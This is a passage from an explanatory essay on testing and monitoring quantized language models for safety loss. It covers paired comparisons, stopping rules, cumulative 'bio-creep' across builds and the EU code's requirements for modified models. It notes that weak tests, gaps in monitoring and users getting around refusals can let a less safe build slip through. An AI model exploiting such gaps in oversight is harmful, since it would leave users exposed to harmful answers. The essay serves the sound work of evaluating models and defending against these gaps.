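A deployer can compare the models much faster than with live monitoring by having both answer the same requests while users see only the original's replies. This comparison is paired, so at the worked example's flip rate it needs about 4,600 requests, or two weeks of traffic. Live monitoring is more useful for problems that such a test can't show, such as users who find a new way around the build's refusals after it refuses them once.

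Rare harms take even longer to detect. If reviewers read 1,000 conversations a month and a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, they need about 30 months for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A classifier can search far more conversations, but it will miss some failures and raise false alarms that people must check.

The European Commission's chapter gives user feedback, reporting channels and rewards for finding faults as examples of monitoring. A deployer that relies on complaints will hear more about refusals of harmless requests than about harmful requests that the build no longer refuses, because a person who got help with fraud has no reason to complain. If the deployer responds only to those complaints, it could make the build less safe.

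Writing a stopping rule before the release makes bad results harder to explain away. If the build is no worse than the original, it should give about 50 harmful answers in the first month of the staged release. The deployer might decide to withdraw it if it gives 62 or more.

| Build's true rate of harmful answers | Chance of withdrawal after one month |
|---|---|
| 5.0% (unchanged) | About 5% |
| 5.8% | About 32% |
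| 8.0% | About 98% |

The rule reliably catches a three-point loss but usually misses the loss that worried the deployer. Checking the total against similar limits every week would raise the chance of withdrawing a harmless build, so the limits have to allow for the number of checks. A count is too slow for a dangerous subject, where a single confirmed harmful answer may be reason enough to pause and investigate.

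The deployer also has to be able to withdraw the quantized model. A company can switch its chatbot back to the original model within minutes, but a publisher can't recall a file that people have already downloaded.

### How small accepted losses add up

A deployer usually makes this decision more than once. It may move from 16 bits to 8, then to 4, then add a compressed cache, and later repeat the quantization with new calibration text. If it compares each build only with the one before, every step can pass while the total loss grows.

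Medical researchers call this *bio-creep*. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, so effectiveness declines over time. In the table below, each new build's refusal rate on harmful requests is one percentage point lower than the previous build's. Each test uses a two-point margin and 2,970 prompts, and 4.8% of labels flip in each comparison.

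| Build | Total loss from the original | Chance of passing against the previous build | Chance of passing against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 point | 80% | 80% |
| Second | 2 points | 80% | 5% |
| Third | 3 points | 80% | Almost none |

If each build is compared only with the previous one, five builds in a row, each one point worse than the last, would all pass about a third of the time, and the final build would be five points worse than the original. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the reference drug's trials against placebo. For a quantized model, the equivalent is to compare every build with the original that the developer evaluated.

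Poor measurement speeds up the decline. In medical trials, some participants switch to the other treatment, which makes the two groups more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% switch, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. It illustrates the effect with four consecutive trials, whose treatments are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the first standard. Easy prompts or a judge that misses harmful replies would have a similar effect on a series of builds. Wide margins add to the problem, and *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* notes that researchers may choose them to avoid the time and cost of very large trials.

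Comparing with the original is not always enough. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies automatic rules for approving updates to medical software, such as a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. One simple rule compares each update with the first approved version, and another compares it with the current version. Neither rule limits the number of mistakes over a long series of updates, and performance often declined under such rules in simulations.

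Every test gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. If a deployer tries 20 builds that are each worse than the original by exactly the allowed margin, and each has a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 64% of the time. Feng and colleagues therefore designed rules that control errors across the whole series, and these reduced the decline without blocking many useful updates. The rules require newly collected data for each test. Feng and colleagues also simulated a patient population that stayed the same, whereas a chatbot's users may change.

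A deployer should keep the original model's weights and software so that it can rerun the model, count every build tested, including failed ones, and use new prompts for important decisions. Comparing a new build with the previous one still helps to find which change caused a problem. When the developer releases a new model, the old original is no longer the right reference for the effect of quantization, but the deployer can still compare the new build's failure rate with an absolute limit.

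### What the authors of the studies recommend

Prasad and Pal found in their survey that most 4-bit builds were no easier to attack than their originals. They conclude that standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models, which already resist harmful requests well. If a model runs at high temperatures, they say that anyone claiming it is safe should report how stable its decisions are over repeated samples, as well as its average attack success rate.

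In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar recommends testing every build directly for safety alongside the quality tests, not only after it passes them. After all the checks, he rejected none of the 16 GGUF builds at Q5_K_M or above, five of the 18 below that level, and nine of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. He calls Q5_K_M a "conservative review floor" but still requires testing at that level. This caution is justified because he tested only six builds at Q5_K_M, and rejecting none of them is compatible with a true rejection rate as high as 39%.

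Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows and testing each 4-bit build against its original. Using 6 bits for some layers of a 4-bit build didn't remove the shift in Qwen2.5-3B. The case for 8 bits rests on non-significant results. For Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreak prompts, the interval for the change in compliance runs from a 3.8-point decrease to a 1.0-point increase. This rules out a large loss of safety in that case, but it doesn't show that every 8-bit build is safe.

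Each of these recommendations suits a different situation, so they conflict less than they seem to. Prasad and Pal's rule is sensible when a test would be more trouble than even a five-point shift, as it might be for a private user or an internal tool that sorts documents. It would be a poor rule for a public service that receives requests about poisons, because the build in use may be unsafe even if most builds are safe. Kadadekar's rule suits that service, where the effort of testing is small compared with the possible harm. But requiring a large test of every build would heavily burden volunteers who publish dozens of them, and could leave people with fewer models to run. Anyone with enough memory can avoid much of the risk without a large test by following Kaya's advice.

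### What the EU code requires for modified models

The EU code is voluntary, and the European Commission describes its safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be between 5 and 15 such companies, and a volunteer who quantizes an open model is not one of them.

Companies that sign the chapter must report to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if something materially undermines that justification, such as a material change in the model's capabilities or behavioral tendencies. If a company made the change deliberately and plans to release the changed model, it must complete a full new risk assessment before the release. The chapter's examples of such changes include further training, new tools and more computing power at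 run time, but not quantization.

A company therefore has to judge whether quantization has materially changed its model, which is hard without testing it. The chapter partly addresses this by calling for lighter evaluations at trigger points that companies choose and justify. A company could make every new quantized build a trigger point and run the full assessment only on builds that showed a worrying change. The chapter also counts widely used versions as part of the model, so a company can't easily ignore a 4-bit version that most of its customers use.

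Some requirements are lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed; for instance, the company doesn't need outside evaluators. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, within a negligible margin of error, and the company must know of no difference that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk. Most quantized builds would meet the condition on capabilities, since quantization rarely makes a model more capable, but a build that refuses fewer harmful requests than the original could meet it too.

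Weak testing could make the condition about known differences easier to meet, because a company that tested a build on only 50 prompts would probably know of no difference. To guard against this, the chapter requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information. This margin is a buffer against uncertainty, unlike the margin in a non-inferiority test. The chapter doesn't specify how wide it should be, so a company with an inconclusive test still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept.
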